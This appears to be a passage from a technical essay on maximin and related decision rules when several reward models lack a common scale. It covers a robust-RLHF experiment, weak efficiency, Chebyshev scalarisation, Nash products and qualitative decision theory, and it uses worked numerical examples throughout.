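The proof doesn't make separately trained reward models comparable. Each has its own mean and standard deviation, and standardising them assumes that a change of one standard deviation matters equally in every model. If the reference policy almost never gives a harmful response, the harmlessness scores may vary very little, so dividing by their standard deviation greatly enlarges any later difference in harmlessness.

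The constraint also barely limits rewards for behaviour that the reference policy never shows, so the adversary can make the worst-case reward for such behaviour arbitrarily low. Liu and colleagues exclude this behaviour from their worst-case figures and report how often it occurs.

They tested the method in four control tasks and one language task. In the language task, a reward model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. They compared their method with ORPO, which penalises an agent for departing from the reference policy's behaviour. In standardised units, the results were:

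| Method | True reward | Proxy reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 8.30 | 0.63 | −1.84 |
| Max-min | 5.38 | 0.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min policy had a much better worst case but a lower true reward than ORPO. In raw units, the true reward was 15.97 for the reference policy, 16.51 for ORPO and 16.32 for max-min.

Liu and colleagues give no worst-case results in raw units because the standardisation is difficult to undo. Converting a value back requires multiplying it by a raw standard deviation and adding a raw mean. The proxy and the true reward each have a raw mean and standard deviation, but the worst-case reward has neither because the adversary constructs it in standardised units.

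Borrowing the mean and standard deviation from another reward function gives arbitrary answers. The published averages imply a standard deviation of about 0.065 for the true reward and 0.095 for the proxy. The max-min policy's worst case of −0.10 becomes about 15.96 with the true reward's mean and standard deviation, but about −0.30 with the proxy's.

### Evidence from sums and a missing experiment

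Research on sums of rewards warns more directly about scale, but those warnings don't carry over to minima. Lee and colleagues discuss an earlier method, MO-ODPO, which compares two responses by their weighted sums of rewards and trains the language model to prefer the one with the higher sum. Unless the rewards share a scale, the reward that varies most determines the result. *MO-GRPO* raises a similar concern about sums.

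The earlier comparison with averaging showed that offsets can change which option has the highest minimum but not which has the highest sum, and that the same scale factor can shift the two choices in opposite directions. An experiment in which normalising improves the results of using a sum therefore can't show how much it would improve a max-min policy.

None of the four studies rescales one reward model, retrains a max-min policy and measures the effect. The arithmetic shows that rescaling can change the policy, but these experiments don't show how large the effect is for language models.

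Researchers could directly test whether the rewards' units affect a max-min policy by training two reward models once, then multiplying one model's scores by several positive factors and training a new policy for each. In a second set of runs, they would add constants instead. Each model's ranking of responses would stay the same, so any consistent change in the policies would come from the units. An independent judge could measure the change through win rates, which don't depend on the reward models' scales.

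## What can be concluded whatever the scales are?

Even if nobody can find a common unit for the models, some conclusions about the maximin choice hold at every scale. The main one is that the rule never picks a policy if another available policy is strictly better under every model. A policy is *weakly efficient* if no available policy beats it in this way. With suitable scale factors, the rule can pick any weakly efficient policy whose values are all positive.

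### Which policies can win at some scale

Dividing each model's values by a particular policy's value under that model can make that policy win. The policy is then worth exactly 1 under every model, so its score, which is its lowest value, is 1. Another policy could score higher only if it were worth more than 1 under every model, and therefore strictly better than the first policy under all of them. If the first policy is weakly efficient, no such policy exists, so the first policy has the highest score, perhaps tied with others.

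In the running example, A has values of 10 and 2, B has 3 and 9, and C has 7 and 6. The policy that nobody would choose, D, has −25 and 1. These factors make A, B and C win in turn:

| Winner | Factor for V1 | Factor for V2 | Lowest value of A | Lowest value of B | Lowest value of C | Lowest value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/10 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −2.5 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.67 | −8.33 |
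| C | 1/7 | 1/6 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 1 | −3.57 |

D can't be chosen at any scale, because the other three policies are better under both models. In general, if a policy is worse than some rival under every model, it stays worse when the models are rescaled by positive factors. Under the model where the rival has its lowest value, the first policy's value is even lower, so its own lowest value is below the rival's. This half of the proof also works with negative values and with offsets, but it needs a finite list of models. With infinitely many, the rival's advantage could shrink towards zero across the models, and the two policies could tie.

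The first half of the proof needs positive values. For example, if we subtract 5 from every value, A and B are still weakly efficient, but neither can win through scaling alone because only C is positive under both models. Positive values are not needed if we can also choose each model's offset freely. Subtracting a policy's own value from each model's column gives that policy 0 under every model, and if it is weakly efficient, no other policy can be above 0 under every model.

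Researchers in multi-objective optimisation have known this result for decades. They look for compromises between goals, such as a bridge's lightness and its rigidity. One of their methods, *Chebyshev scalarisation*, measures how far a solution falls short of the ideal on each goal, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the largest product. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, credit Choo and Atkins (1983) with the theorem that a solution is weakly efficient exactly when some set of weights makes it optimal.

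Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, give the corresponding result for policies with several reward functions. They measure each shortfall from a point just above the best achievable value, so the shortfall is the policy's regret plus a tiny constant. Minimax regret with free scale factors is therefore as permissive as maximin. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) states a version for costs that uses no ideal point and is closer to the proof above. The result for offsets has a counterpart in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, by De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026). Their method uses a reference point, corresponding to the offsets, and a direction, corresponding to the scales. Even with the direction fixed, moving the reference point can reach every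 weakly efficient solution.

Averaging with free scales can exclude more policies than the maximin rule with free scales. Qiu and colleagues show that every weakly efficient policy maximises some weighted sum if policies can randomise, but that some may not if policies can't. If C's values were 6 and 5, the maximin rule would still pick it without any rescaling. No weighted sum would, because C would beat A only if V2's weight were more than 4/3 of V1's, and B only if it were less than 3/4 of V1's.

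Weak efficiency excludes fewer policies as the list of models grows. If ten models ranked the policies independently at random, a given policy would beat another under all ten about once in a thousand times. If any model gives every policy the same value, no policy is strictly better than another under that model, so weak efficiency excludes none. Adding such a model to the example would make even D weakly efficient.

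### Which policies win at every scale

If all the values are positive, a policy has the highest minimum at every scale only if it is best under every model. Suppose we choose one model and multiply the values of all the others by a large enough number. Each policy's minimum is then its value under the chosen model, so the winning policy must be best under that model. Since we could have chosen any model, a policy that wins at every scale must be best under all of them. Conversely, a policy that is best under every model remains so after any rescaling, so no other policy can have a higher minimum.

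None of A, B and C passes, because A is best under model 1 and B is best under model 2. D doesn't affect this, since it always scores below zero and the others always score above zero.

If some values are negative, a policy can win at every scale without being best under any model, as C does after we subtract 5 from every value.

### Reporting a range of scales

Most weakly efficient policies win at some scales and lose at others, so a designer can report the range over which each one wins. C wins when the factor for V2 is between 0.5 and 3.5, so the designer only needs to know whether the right factor lies in that range. The best measure of the range's length is the ratio of its endpoints, here 7, because that ratio stays the same if we rescale V1 instead. By this measure, A's range, from 3.5 to infinity, is no longer than B's, from 0 to 0.5, so the length of A's range doesn't make A the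 likely winner.

Each limit of the range comes from comparing two specific results. At 3.5, A's value under model 2 equals C's value under model 1. Model 1 favours A over C, and model 2 favours C over A. If A's value under model 2 is higher than C's under model 1, both of A's values exceed C's value under model 1, so A has the higher minimum. If it is lower, both of C's values exceed A's value under model 2, so C has the higher minimum.

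A designer can therefore ask an expert whether A's result under model 2 is worse than C's under model 1, and whether C's result under model 2 is better than B's under model 1. If both answers are yes, the rule picks C, whatever the scale factors and offsets are. The expert has to compare levels across models only for these two pairs of results.

If the offset is uncertain too, a range of scales can be misleading. Suppose we multiply V2 by c and then add d. C wins when d is between 3 − 6c and 7 − 2c, so for every positive c, there is some offset that makes C win. At c = 4, for example, A wins without an offset, but C wins if d is between −21 and −1.

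With more than two models, each additional model has its own relative scale, and the range becomes a region that the designer may have to sample. Repeating the learning process for each sample would be slow. Qiu and colleagues describe an algorithm that explores the environment once, before anyone chooses the weights, and then computes a policy for any number of weights without exploring again. It minimises the largest weighted regret, so it would suit a sensitivity report for minimax regret. It produces randomised policies, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how to compute deterministic ones efficiently.

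The designer can also look for features shared by all the policies that might win. Suppose the policies control a repair robot and the factor for V2 is certainly at least 1, so only A or C can win. If both start by ordering the same spare part, the designer can order it now and settle the scale later. This justifies the order only as the first step of A or C, because a policy that ordered the part and then did something else might be worse than either.

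Removing D is safe at every scale, because it never wins under maximin.

### Choosing among tied policies

Weak efficiency still allows some wasteful choices. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, action A has rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 under two reward functions, and action B has 0.8 and 0.7. A is weakly efficient because B only ties with it under the first function. If we multiply the second function's rewards by 4 or more, both actions have a lowest value of 0.8, so they tie under maximin.

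A stricter standard avoids this. A policy is *efficient* if no other policy is at least as good under every model and better under at least one. If maximin selects only one policy at a given scale, that policy must be efficient, because any other policy that was at least as good under every model would have tied with or beaten it.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) uses this standard to choose among tied policies. The models share one reward function and differ only in their transition probabilities. In the paper, a policy is called *best-effort* if it is efficient across all possible transition probabilities.

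In their example, an agent starts in a state with no reward and can move to one that gives a reward of 1 per step. One action moves it there with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If ξ is 0, the agent never gets there, so all policies tie with a worst-case value of 0. But the second action is better whenever ξ is above 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ξ = 0.5, always choosing the second action has a value of about 6.2, compared with 4.5 for the first.

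Abate and colleagues prove that at least one maximin winner is always best-effort, provided that the probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states. To find one, they first keep the maximin winners with the highest best-case value. If several remain, they compare how their values change as the probabilities move between the worst case and the best.

They tested the best-case step on grids where an agent could slip. PRISM, a widely used planning tool, settled ties largely by the order the actions were listed in. On a grid with 100 states, PRISM chose the best-effort action in 22% of states when that action was always listed second, and in 90% when it was always listed first. Adding the best-case step raised both figures to 100%. On a grid with 10,000 states, the step increased the running time from about 49 seconds to 54.

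Best-effort policies would also make sense for models with separate reward functions, because checking for dominance only compares values within each model. The best-case step would not make sense for them, because finding a policy's highest value across models requires comparable levels, just as finding its lowest does. A designer could instead choose the tied policy with the highest weighted sum of values, using any positive weights. The weights might affect which policy is chosen, but it would always be efficient. Which policies tie would still depend on the units.

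### Multiplying the values

If zero has a fixed meaning under each model and every value is positive, the decision-maker can multiply each policy's values together instead of taking the lowest, and then needs no common unit. A scores 20, B scores 27 and C scores 42, so C ranks highest. Multiplying V2 by 100 multiplies all three scores by 100, so the ranking stays the same.

The decision-maker can include probabilities by raising each value to the power of its model's probability before multiplying. B then wins if model 1's probability is below about 0.32, A wins if it is above about 0.75, and C wins in between. Rescaling V2 leaves these limits unchanged, although it would move them under averaging.

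The choice of zero still matters. Adding 8 to V2 changes the products to 100 for A, 51 for B and 98 for C, so A wins. Negative values cause a worse problem, because a policy worth −25 and −2 has a product of 50, which is higher than C's, although the policy is harmful under both models. The decision-maker therefore has to exclude policies with negative values before multiplying.

Economists use the same rule as a theory of bargaining. In the *Nash bargaining solution*, two parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) notes that changing either party's scale doesn't affect the solution, so normalising the utilities first makes no difference. If the status quo is worth 2 and 1, as before, the products of the gains are 8 for A, 8 for B and 25 for C, so the solution is C. The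 Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also picked C, but it used the best available value under each model. The Nash product's ranking of two policies doesn't depend on which others are available, as long as the status quo stays the same.

Hypotheses don't bargain, so the rule needs some other justification. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out that the option with the highest product also has the highest geometric mean, which for two values is the square root of the product. It also mentions Garrabrant's defence of Nash bargaining, in which a person maximises a geometric average over who they might turn out to be. This defence seems to suit models at least as well as people, since the decision-maker really is unsure which model is correct. But it doesn't explain why someone should use a geometric average instead of the usual arithmetic one.

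If randomising is allowed and no policy has a negative value, the product rule's winner with two models achieves at least half of the best possible value under each, whatever their scales. Suppose some policy were more than twice as good as the winner under one model. Switching to it with a small probability p would raise the winner's value under that model by more than a fraction p, and lower its value under the other by at most a fraction p. For small enough p, the product would rise, so the winner couldn't have had the highest product.

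This guarantee fails without randomising. A policy worth 100 under model 1 and 1 under model 2 has a product of 100, so it would beat C, even though it achieves only a ninth of B's value under model 2. The product rule can select a policy that does very badly under one model if it does well enough under another, which maximin is meant to prevent.

We can also combine the two rules. An *infrafunction* scores each lottery by its lowest expected utility over a set of utility functions, much as maximin scores a randomised policy. Suppose several infrafunctions are never negative, none is zero everywhere, and each is defined only up to a positive scale factor. Their geometric average is then another infrafunction, also defined only up to a positive scale factor. When the infrafunctions are ordinary utility functions, this average is highest at the Nash bargaining solution. It also ranks all the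 other lotteries, and we can average it with further infrafunctions.

This helps when some models share units with each other but not with the rest. Suppose V1 and V2 are both in dollars, while a third model uses an unknown unit and gives A, B and C values of 4, 1 and 2. Multiplying each option's lower dollar value by its value in the third model gives 8, 3 and 12, so C has the highest product whatever the third model's unit is. Khmelnitskaya's theorem about groups of comparable models doesn't rule this out, because it requires an unrestricted domain, and here every value is positive and each zero is fixed.

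Geometric averages also avoid a problem with infinitely many models. Suppose the nth model has probability 1/2ⁿ and the values of A and B differ by 4ⁿ, with A better in odd-numbered models and B better in even-numbered ones. The arithmetic average of the differences is 2 − 4 + 8 − 16 + …, which does not converge. Each model's scale factor multiplies every policy's geometric average by the same amount, so we can ignore it.

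### Ranking policies within each model

A designer with neither a common unit nor a fixed zero can still use each model's ranking of the policies. The designer gives the worst policy under each model 1 point, the next 2 and the best 3, then chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest. A and B each get 3 points under one model and 1 under the other, while C gets 2 under both, so the designer chooses C.

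The points don't reflect how much the policies differ in value. If C were worth 3.1 and 2.1, it would be barely better than the worst policy under each model, but it would still get 2 points under both and win. The method also assumes that second place under one model is as good as second place under another, so it compares levels across models even though it doesn't use any values.

The result also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose we add two policies, one worth 8 under model 1 and 1 under model 2, and the other worth 9 and 1.5. A is better than both under each model, so nobody would choose them. But they rank between C and A under model 1 and below A under model 2. This raises A's lowest score to 3 points while C's stays at 2, so A wins.

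### Ordinal scales still have to be shared

*Qualitative decision theory* studies choices based on orderings instead of numerical utilities and probabilities, partly because people find orderings easier to provide. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000), in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, show that maximin needs only an ordering. Their agent applies the rule to the states it knows are possible. The values could be labels such as "bad", "fair" and "good", as long as a single ordering covers every combination of action and state.

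Brafman and Tennenholtz give the example of Alex, who likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes every other kind. He finds an unmarked bar, and eats it if he knows it is either Swiss or American. If he follows maximin, he must consider missing out on Swiss chocolate worse than eating American chocolate, so he is comparing results in two different states. If he would also eat a bar that is either Swiss or French, he must eat one that could be any of the three. They call this property *closure under unions*, and prove that when an agent has two actions, any pattern of choices with this property fits maximin for some ordering of the values.

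With more actions, the comparisons between states must also be consistent with each other. Their earlier paper, *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory* (1996), gives the example of someone who would rather ski than walk when it snows, would rather walk than ski when it rains, and walks when unsure which to expect. For this person, skiing in rain is worse than walking in snow. If jogging in warm weather is worse still, it must also be worse than walking in snow. So if they prefer walking to jogging in warm weather and jogging to walking in snow, they should walk when unsure whether to expect warm weather or snow.

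Someone could compare models in the same way, by choosing between A and C while unsure which model is correct. Choosing C would show that they consider A's result under model 2 worse than C's under model 1. But as with Mononen's result, the person must already have a view on how the models compare. The choices also wouldn't show which rule the person follows. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that any pattern of choices that fits maximin also fits minimax regret and the competitive ratio, though the values may differ.

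Taking the plausibility of each state into account can require another shared scale. Fargier and Perny (1999), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, discuss a version of maximin in which a state with plausibility π can't lower an act's score below 1 − π. Suppose state 1 has plausibility 1 and state 2 has plausibility 0.5. One act gives the best of four outcomes in state 1 and the worst in state 2, while another gives the second-best in state 1 and the third-best in state 2. If the outcomes have utilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the acts score 0.4 and 0.3, so the first wins. If the utilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the acts score 0.6 and 0.7, so the second wins, although the order of the outcomes and the plausibility of the states haven't changed. The *commensurability assumption* is that plausibility and utility share a scale,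 so that it is meaningful to ask whether an outcome's utility is above or below 0.5.

Fargier and Perny drop this assumption and require the ranking of two acts to depend only on which act does better in each state. The remaining rules compare the plausibility of the states that favour each act. They don't need comparable levels, so they also work when each model has its own reward function. But if plausibility means probability, the rule works like a majority vote, and its preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three equally probable models rank policies P, Q and R in the orders PQR, QRP and RPQ. Then P beats Q under two of the three models, Q beats R under two, and R beats P under two.

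Dubois, Fargier and Prade (1997), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, avoid these cycles by making a set of states only as plausible as its most plausible member. They find that the resulting rule is either very indecisive or very risky. In the running example, if the two models are equally plausible, A, B and C all tie. If model 1 is even slightly more plausible, A wins, however badly it does under model 2.
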